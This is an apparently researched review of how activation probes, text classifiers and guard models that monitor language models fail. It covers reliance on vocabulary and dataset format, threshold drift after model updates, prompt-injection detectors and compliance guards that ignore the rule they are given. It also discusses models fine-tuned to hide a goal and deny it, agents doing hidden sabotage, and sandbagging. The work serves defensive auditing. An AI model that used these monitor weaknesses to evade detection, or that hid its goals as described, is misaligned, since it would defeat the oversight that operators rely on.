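Schwarz fitted a probe to each of five language models, using 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Each probe's weight vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to Twin-70. Depending on the model, the probes flagged 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests, but also 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

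The probes did respond to the difference between the requests, scoring the harmful one higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But scores varied so much from pair to pair that a harmless request in one pair often outscored a harmful request in another, so no single threshold could separate harmful requests from harmless ones well.

The table compares these probes with text-only classifiers and with probes that Schwarz trained on other data. In the broad test, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones were XSTest's safe prompts.

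| Classifier | Training data | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, five models | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character sequences | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| Covariance-adjusted probes, three models | separate reference collection | – | 0.945–0.974 |
| Probes, three models | matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
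| Word counts | matched pairs | – | 0.955 |

On the broad test, word counts perform nearly as well as the probes, similar to what Wang and colleagues found. On Twin-70, word counts fall almost to chance, while the probes keep a fair amount of their ability to rank requests. These probes therefore respond to more than vocabulary, but the additional signal is too weak for a useful monitor.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, similarly concluded that probes "only partly" go beyond the words in a prompt. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both classes. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On ORBench, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of prompts that sound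 harmful but aren't, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 3 of 250. This difference doesn't show that Schwarz's probes are better, because a classifier that captures almost nothing of a request's meaning can also have a low false-positive rate on XSTest. The word-count classifier flagged only 4.8% of the safe prompts and the character-based one 0.8%, yet both failed badly on Twin-70. The false-positive rate depends heavily on the training data and the threshold.

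### Contrastive training

If matched pairs expose the problem, training on them might fix it. For a linear probe, the difference in score between a harmful prompt and its harmless partner, before conversion to a probability, is

u·(x₁ − x₂)

so anything that contributes equally to both activation vectors cancels out. A probe trained to make this difference positive must use something that distinguishes the two prompts, and if they share their vocabulary, the presence of an alarming word won't help.

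*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a method of this kind, called Contrastive Intent Probing. The paper reports substantially better results than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary. However, it describes the experiment as a "preliminary pilot study", so the method is promising but not yet an established remedy.

Schwarz's matched pairs provide a larger test of the general approach, though the probes were trained with ordinary labels rather than a contrastive objective. Probes trained on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of 0.980–0.995. On two other collections totaling 337 pairs, the same probes reached 0.930–0.982 without further training.

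A word-count classifier trained on the Twin-70 pairs still reached 0.955, so matching the pairs by topic had not matched their vocabulary. The harmful requests probably use different verbs from the harmless ones, such as "deploy" where the partner has "analyse". Some of this difference is legitimate evidence, since the verb indicates what the user wants done. Still, a probe could do well on these pairs by learning which verbs go with which label, and it would then fail on a harmful request that uses a verb typical of harmless ones. An auditor therefore needs to run a word-count baseline on the pairs to see how well vocabulary still predicts the label.

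A few technical terms in a harmless expert discussion can also trigger probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes a change in training to reduce this reliance on isolated keywords. Its tests include harmless prompts that each contain several biology terms, a sensible check for any probe meant to detect biological weapons requests.

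### Lies, jokes and rehearsed lines

Probes for deception have the same problem with different cues. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained to detect deception by a Llama model. One was trained on pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, the other on role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

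In the tests, the model often made false statements without trying to fool anyone. In one test it was sarcastic, and in another it played a game that allows only wrong answers. In the "recital" test, it played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Both probes flagged 87–100% of the responses in these three tests.

Both probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or answered as a visiting alien, with false positive rates below 36%. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the other probe flagged 4%.

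Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false content or the topic of deception, rather than to an intent to deceive. Their results support the general conclusion but don't show which cue matters. The alien's answers may often have been true, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country. Paraphrases may have scored lower because the probe averages over the whole response, which in the published example includes honest remarks about the paraphrasing. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other probes, training sets or models.

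A probe could also react to instructions in the text, such as a system prompt that tells a model to underperform, without detecting any change in how the model approaches the task. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, filtered out evidence of this kind in three settings: deliberate underperformance, flattery of the user's opinions, and bias. Probe AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

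### What more data can do

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer the strongest evidence on the other side. They gave up on detecting intent and instead trained probes to detect when a model makes statements it believes to be false. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as they added training data, up to the full set.

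They name and control for two confounders, transcript length and number of messages. They also mix in text that the tested models did not write, so that a probe cannot use authorship as a cue. They don't name vocabulary as a confounder, but the way they built the data controls for much of it.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. "Yes" is true if the first answer was honest and false if it wasn't, and the reverse holds for "No". If all four combinations are equally common, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself.

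No classifier that only adds up points for words can solve this task. Suppose it adds a points for a dishonest first answer, b points for "no", and a constant c, and labels the reply false if the total is positive. The two false cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c > 0. The two true cases require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, so a + b + 2c < 0, which contradicts the first result. The probe can succeed only if the language model has already related the reply to the earlier answer, or if the probe is complex enough to do so itself.

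The main results are for agents with a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tests and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. These figures are weak evidence on whether the probes respond to vocabulary, because the action-only monitors did nearly as well and the suspicious commands were visible in the actions.

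A more informative test used models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models both denied having a particular goal, but one had that goal and was lying, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not tell from them which model was lying. The probe separated the lying transcripts from the truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

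That comparison holds the text nearly constant but changes the model, so the probe might be reacting to some other effect of the fine-tuning. A second test keeps the model the same and compares its denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it doesn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The questions name different goals, so the words differ, but a probe responding only to certain words would have to score the model's own goal higher in model after model. The results of the two tests together are hard to explain by vocabulary.

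Hollinsworth and colleagues were detecting false statements by a model, not harmful intent in a user, so they haven't refuted Wang and colleagues. They do show that a probe trained on varied data, with the obvious cues deliberately decoupled from the label, can respond to something that isn't evident from the text. Elaborate probes were also not essential, since on most of the larger models, ensembles of linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the best design at detecting sabotage.

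### A bad probe or a poor representation

When a probe fails one of these tests, the result applies only to that weight vector, fitted by one method to one dataset. The activations may still represent harm. Showing that they do not would require ruling out every reasonable way of reading them, and a single method that succeeded would disprove the claim.

Wang and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They describe superficial pattern-learning as "inherent to the probing paradigm", and they plot the activations to show that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions cluster together. But these plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, so they could miss a difference in harmfulness that lies along a direction with much less variation.

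When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the language models were right 96.5–100% of the time. This suggests that the models contain the information needed to recognize harmful prompts and that the probes fail to extract it. But the prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, standard datasets on which trigger words may be enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the evidence is weaker. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a much better test.

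Schwarz's experiments make the case more convincingly. For three of the language models, the original probes had an AUROC of 0.701–0.812 on Twin-70. Schwarz then fitted new probes to the same models using a separate reference collection of harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories, without using labels from the matched pairs, and adjusted for directions in which activations vary widely anyway. The new probes reached 0.945–0.974 and ranked every pair correctly. The same language models therefore evidently supported both a poor probe and a good one, although several things changed at once, including the layer and the way of combining tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

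The fitting method alone can affect how well a probe performs. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared probes that use the average activation of each class with probes that optimise a linear boundary. The optimised boundaries did better on data like the training data, with an average AUROC of 0.954 against 0.911, but class averages performed more reliably on the hardest benchmarks left out of training. On Twin-70, however, Schwarz found that optimised boundaries beat class averages for all five models. A developer therefore can't know in advance which method is safer and has to test the probe that will be deployed.

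A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good monitor. With thresholds set on the reference collection, Schwarz's improved probes caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and wrongly flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. With the same thresholds, they caught 56–91% of the harmful requests in the other three collections.

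## Testing a monitor on datasets and model versions it has not seen

Schwarz's improved probes generally caught fewer harmful requests in collections other than Twin-70. The usual test would not have revealed this. Developers typically combine several datasets, shuffle the prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. Every dataset then contributes to both the training and test sets, so a monitor can do well on the test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

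A monitor can often recognise a text's source easily, because each dataset has its own format and style, and the source is often enough to predict the label. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and a corpus of office emails may contain only harmless text. A monitor that learns to treat anything with a subject line as harmless will classify all of those emails correctly, and the test will not reveal that it might miss a dangerous email later.

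### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for linear probes that detect malicious prompts, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, leaving 17. Only six of the 17 contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Another six are entirely malicious, and five are entirely harmless.

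Based on the published counts for this mixture, a rule that used only each prompt's source dataset, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. A rule that instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the probe on every dataset but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary random splits and 0.912 on unseen datasets. It therefore ranked 8.8% of malicious–harmless pairs in the wrong order on unseen datasets, up from 0.4% with random splits.

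AUROC also fell on three other models, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two smaller Qwen models. Across all four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. The table shows the Llama probe's results on the six datasets that come with an official test set. The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

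| Dataset | Contents | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | office emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | context manipulation | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
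| Deepset | political bias, overrides | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The largest drop is on Jayavibhav, which is half malicious, so recognising that a prompt comes from this dataset doesn't reveal its label. Wholly malicious and wholly harmless datasets therefore can't fully explain the drops. The probe probably also learned patterns that separate the two classes within Jayavibhav but not elsewhere.

However, a drop doesn't always indicate a shortcut. Mosscap is the benchmark's only dataset of password-extraction attempts, so a probe trained without it has to recognise a kind of attack it has hardly seen. Even a probe with no shortcuts might struggle. To test whether the probe relies on a shortcut, an auditor could put harmless questions under Mosscap's system prompt, which is the same for every prompt in the dataset. If the probe flagged a question about the weather under that system prompt, it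 would be responding to the format.

The test can also be too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so training on one partly makes up for leaving out the other. Fomin's probe averaged 71.1% accuracy on the two when each was left out separately, and 44.6% when the whole category was left out.

Results for one language model may not hold for another. Without InjecAgent in the training data, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in that dataset, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Unfamiliar inputs can also differ from the training data in ways other than their source, such as length. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs had difficulty with the shift from short inputs to long ones, so an auditor should test that shift separately.

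### Detectors already in circulation

Fomin trained probes for this experiment. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran a similar check on fifteen released detectors of prompt injection, most of them small text classifiers. The test inputs included the outputs of software tools, which a detector would screen when used inside an AI agent. Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in each test.

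A detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, the most of the fifteen detectors tested, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01).

PIGuard's published training data suggest why. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails and tables with attacks inserted, so PIGuard had learned from inputs of the same form as those in Liu's BIPIA test. It had not simply memorised the attacks, because the test used only attack instructions that were absent from the training data.

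A second comparison supports this explanation. PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the product names returned by a simulated shop's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. The comparison is rough because the second group has only nine distinct attacks.

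Format also causes false alarms. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs and kept the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it still caught about 74% of injections. This was in effect a counterfactual test for reliance on a surface cue, and PIGuard failed it. PIGuard was still a poor detector at the stricter threshold without the field names, catching only 3.0% of the injections.

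### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows that a monitor does worse on unfamiliar data but not which of its features are responsible. To investigate this, Fomin trained a probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. The probe has one coefficient for each feature, so Fomin could see how each coefficient changes when a dataset is left out of the training data.

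Let w_j be the coefficient of feature j in the full model, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio of the two over all datasets:

r_j = minᵢ ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full model, 1.9 without the first dataset, 2.1 without the second and 0.06 without the third. The ratios to the full-model coefficient are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the feature's retention, which is the smallest ratio, is 0.03. Heavy dependence on a single dataset is therefore enough for a low score. A negative value means that leaving out at least one dataset makes the feature count as evidence for the opposite label.

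Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On the Llama model, the share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. It also depends on how many features one examines. With the cut-off at 0.5, it rises from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

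Only comparing how often features are active on malicious and harmless prompts would have missed some of these features. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, which makes them look useful, but one of the six kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

A feature can have low retention without representing a surface cue. Fomin attributes six of the shortcut features to Mosscap. A feature that responded to requests for a secret password would also lose most of its coefficient without Mosscap, even though such requests are what make those prompts attacks. Conversely, if many datasets phrase their harmful requests as commands, a feature that responds to commands keeps its coefficient whichever dataset is left out, even though it represents a surface cue. Retention shows which features depend on one dataset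 for their importance, but the auditor still has to examine what each feature responds to.

### Removing the suspect features

Removing the 14 features made almost no difference to the poor results on unseen datasets. Average AUROC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt went from 0.867 to 0.866, with a gain of 2.8 points on Deepset and a loss of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for the missing ones. The dictionary has 131,072 features, so many others could carry similar information.

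Fomin also tested whether the activations as a whole reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A diagnostic probe trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Two further measurements suggest that the safety probe uses this information. First, the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset contain 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with an expected 0.4% for 16 random directions out of 4,096. Second, removing those 16 directions from the activations and retraining the safety probe lowered its accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

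That average combines a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, with a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions evidently carry misleading information for LLMail and useful information for InjecAgent. Attack datasets differ partly in the kind of attack they contain, so a method that erases everything specific to a dataset also erases some of the evidence of harm.

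This overlap may explain why standard remedies failed. Fomin tried seven, including removing these directions and removing the shortcut features. Another remedy trained the classifier against an adversary trained to identify the dataset, and others gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the attack categories. Average accuracy on unseen datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, with the best result coming from removing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma. Fomin did not search all settings, so a better-tuned version might do more.

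None of the seven remedies added new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their deception probes kept improving as they added transcripts from varied sources, which makes broader data look more promising than reweighting the same datasets. However, their task was different, and nobody has shown that broader data would close the gap Fomin reported.

### Weighting explanations by retention

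An operator may want to know why a probe flagged a particular prompt. For a probe on SAE features, the obvious way to find out is to list each feature's contribution to the score, which is its activation z_j multiplied by its coefficient w_j.

In one of Fomin's examples, a user asks the model to play an AI from a parallel universe and explain how to make "energetic materials". The two largest contributions to the probe's score come from features described as "toxic roleplay" and "harmful AI responses", which fit the prompt well. The third comes from a feature described as "non-English/encoding", although the prompt is in plain English. Features for garbled characters and multilingual text are also among the top ten. The descriptions may be wrong, or the probe may be raising its score for something unrelated to the attack.

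Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention:

influence_j = z_j · w_j · r_j

Multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention reduces a 10-point contribution with a retention of 0.03 to 0.3, while a 4-point contribution with a retention of 1 stays at 4. In a test on 1,000 prompts, this calculation changed which features were among the 20 most influential for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and their replacements averaged 0.990. That difference follows largely from the formula, which favours features with high retention. Fomin left the question of whether people consider the new explanations better to future work.

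The weighting may help an analyst understand what is dangerous about a prompt, but it is unsuitable for an audit. The probe's output still depends on the original contributions, including those from shortcut features. Ranking these features lower makes the list a less faithful explanation of the output and can hide the dependence the auditor is looking for. The unweighted contributions, listed with each feature's retention, would be more useful.

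### When the threshold no longer fits

Even when a monitor still ranks prompts well, its threshold may be wrong for new data. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but the same thresholds caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in ORBench.

A change to the language model can have the same effect even if the prompts stay the same. A monitoring probe takes the model's activations as input, so updating the model can change the probe's verdict on a given text. A guard model has its own weights, so the update doesn't change its verdict on that text.

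In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in 18 cases covering 16 updates to public models. They trained each probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new version. The table shows five of the cases. The false-positive ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

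| Update | False-positive ratio | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

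An operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the problems in the first and last cases. In the first, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cases. In the last, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

AUROC does not detect such changes because an update can shift the scores without reordering them. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 15% of the harmless prompts.

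Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the change in the false-positive rate from the new mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless inputs. Their preregistered predictions were correct to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially.

It is unclear how common the problem is. In the first group, which consists mostly of base models turned into chat models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, which covers later releases and individual training steps, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

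### Does the ranking survive?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that an update can do more serious damage than affecting the threshold, though Shire and Kim's results might suggest otherwise. After fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, depending on the method. Storing the model's weights at lower precision was much safer, with at most 3.3% of probes losing that much. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes trained on XSTest were the least fragile.

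Duan's figures cover six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. The studies also used different models, tasks and fine-tuning data, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the discrepancy. In Duan's experiments, retraining the probe on the updated model typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated activations still contained information that the old weight vector no longer extracted.

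Tsatsos reached a more optimistic conclusion about how well probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones on new model versions. Probes trained on four base models kept almost the same AUROC on XSTest when applied to chat versions and to distilled versions, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. But on the distilled versions, the probes wrongly flagged 38–68% of ORBench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29–42% on the base models.

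Shire and Kim observed a similar change on XSTest after the Mistral update in the first row of the table. At one middle layer, the share of safe prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5.3% on the base model to 48.0% on the chat model. An auditor who saw only the base model result would have reported little overreaction to alarming words, which would have been badly wrong for the chat model. An audit of a probe therefore applies only to the model version the auditor tested.

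The operator can repair part of the damage without new labels by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of updates, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it did not always restore detection. In the first Mistral case, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. The new threshold controls only how many of the stored prompts the probe flags, so the auditor has to repeat the counterfactual tests on the new version to find out whether the probe now reacts to different words or formats.

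## Changing the rule while keeping the case the same

The tests so far changed the case, the dataset or the model version. With a policy-conditioned guard, an auditor can also change the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90 days. A guard should flag this case. If the auditor raises the limit to 500 days, the guard should pass the same case. The paper uses the term "rule blindness" for monitors whose verdicts stay the same when the rule changes.

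An auditor can reverse the rule, swap it for an unrelated one, or delete it. Reversal is the clearest test because the correct verdict under the new rule is known. An unrelated rule usually doesn't apply to the case, so the guard should find no violation. Deletion is harder to interpret because, although there is no rule to violate, a guard might reasonably fall back on a general idea of harm or on a law it learned in training.

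### Deleting the rule

Sadhu and colleagues ran the deletion test on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy law and the content policies of companies such as Reddit. Each case pairs a rule with a scenario. The published cases also state the outcome, such as a fine, but the researchers removed it.

They built a monitoring probe for this. Like Schwarz's probes, it uses the direction between the average activations of the two classes, here taken at the last token. The table shows its mean AUROC on a small Llama model, alongside that of a word-count baseline.

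| Text given to the monitor | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 | – |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting the rule raised the probe's mean AUROC by 0.003, with no significant drop in any of the 20 domains. Two larger Llama models also showed no significant drops. Two Qwen models each showed significant drops in two domains, but the mean fell by less than 0.004.

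The researchers fitted a new probe for each row of the table, so the result shows that a probe can do this task equally well without the rule. It doesn't show that a probe fitted with the rule is unaffected by the rule. Testing that would require keeping the probe fixed and editing only the text. The probe also takes its activation at the end of the text, where the scenario is. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule last instead, AUROC fell to 0.668.

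They also tested guards with fixed lists of harms, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. These guards never received the rule, so their verdicts could not depend on it. Their results reflect this limit of scope and can't be used to judge how well a guard uses a rule it does receive.

An operator might still try to put a custom rule into such a guard. In a follow-up, *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced Llama Guard 3's list of harms with the rule for each case. The guard answered "compliant" about 98% of the time and was right on 51% of cases, barely better than chance. The researchers attribute this to using the guard for a task it was not trained for.

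### When ignoring the rule is rational

Ignoring the rule may be a reasonable response to a monitor's data, because the rule adds nothing when the scenario alone predicts the label. This happens in OmniCompliance, where a word-count classifier scores 0.931 without the rule and lower with it. Many of the scenarios evidently describe conduct that sounds like a violation of some rule.

The follow-up study tested this objection with general-purpose language models as judges. Each model received a rule and a scenario from OmniCompliance and answered "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not", and counted how many verdicts changed.

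| Model | Changed by deletion | Changed by swap | Changed by negation | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |

About half of the sampled cases are violations, and they should rarely break an unrelated rule. A model that strictly applied the swapped rule would therefore change nearly half of its verdicts, but these models changed 8–12% of theirs. This may be partly because the prompts cut each rule off after 300 characters, which could remove the clause that mattered.

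The accuracy columns support the objection. Three of the four models did about as well without the rule, so they didn't need it on most of these cases. The same paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B was more sensitive to rule changes on ContractNLI, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a contract excerpt. The paper treated the statement as the rule, and changing it altered 31.8% of verdicts on average, compared with 8.1% on OmniCompliance.

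Sadhu and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Swapping the rule changed 73–78% of verdicts on these cases. They take this as evidence that models track the rule when it matters. The argument is partly circular, because they selected cases where removing the rule changed the verdict, and a borderline verdict that flips after one edit may well flip after another. Between 94 and 187 cases met the condition for each model, but only six met it for all four. If these were the cases that need the rule, the sets should overlap much more.

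### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

In their first study, Sadhu and colleagues checked whether other compliance benchmarks have the same weakness as OmniCompliance. They ran word-count baselines on seven public benchmarks and judged that four cannot show whether a monitor uses the rule.

| Benchmark | Best word-count AUROC | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | solvable from words |
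| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | solvable from words |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | solvable from words |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | solvable from words |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | usable |

The words that give away the label are in different places in different benchmarks. On SafePyramid, a classifier that saw only the rule scored above 0.90 and one that saw only the conversation scored 0.500, because some rules are violated much more often than others. On AIReg-Bench, human experts assigned the labels, but they were still predictable from the style of the documents. IFEval is the cleanest of the seven. It uses a program to check whether a response followed formatting instructions.

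On DynaBench, the word-count classifier's score depends on which data it was trained on. It reached 0.982 when the researchers trained it on part of the test set and tested it on the rest, but it did little better than chance when they trained it on the benchmark's official training data. The test set therefore contains giveaway words, but a guard trained on the official training data would not necessarily have learned them.

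Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 OmniCompliance domains. It did so in 11. In 14 domains, the strongest baseline was a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews. That direction had a mean AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.952 for the probe, so detecting negative tone could account for much of the probe's apparent ability to detect violations.

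An earlier calculation had found that 13 domains passed, enough for the probe to pass the test overall. But it had left out the film-review baseline by mistake, and one domain had passed only because of a rounding error in the significance threshold. The researchers deserve credit for reporting the failed test. Because of that failure, the probe's AUROC of 0.952 is weak evidence that it detects anything specific to compliance.

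### Two rules and two scenarios

A fair test needs cases in which the label can't be predicted from the scenario alone. One approach is to pair each scenario with two rules, one that permits the conduct and one that forbids it. Sadhu and colleagues built 208 such pairs, and small classifiers fitted to language models' activations on them reached an AUROC of up to 0.943. But the case with the forbidding rule was always labelled "violation", so a classifier could succeed by detecting strict-sounding rules without using the scenario.

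Their crossed benchmark removes this possibility. Each of its 200 templates has two rules and two scenarios, which combine into four cases, 800 in total. A numeric comparison determines every label, so nobody has to judge whether a rule was broken.

One template concerns simplified due diligence, a lighter set of checks that banks may apply to some customers. Both scenarios involve a dormant account with a $2,500 balance at the same bank, but the account is retail in one and institutional in the other.

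| Rule: lighter checks allowed for | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| retail accounts below $1,000, institutional accounts below $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| retail accounts below $5,000, institutional accounts below $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule appears in one violation and one compliant case, and so does each scenario. A classifier given only the rule has to give both of that rule's cases the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of a classifier given only the scenario.

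Adding a score for the rule to a score for the scenario doesn't work either, for the same reason that adding up points for words fails on the yes/no replies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set. To get all four right, a monitor has to find the account type in the scenario, look up that type's limit in the rule, and compare the limit with the balance.

The table gives the AUROC of each monitor and the share of templates on which it got all four cases right. Random guessing would get all four right on 6.25% of templates. A monitor that responds to only one of the texts always gets exactly two cases right, so its share is 0%.

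| Monitor | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, rule and scenario | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| The researchers' probe, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Best probe fitted to the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| LPG, a policy-conditioned guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
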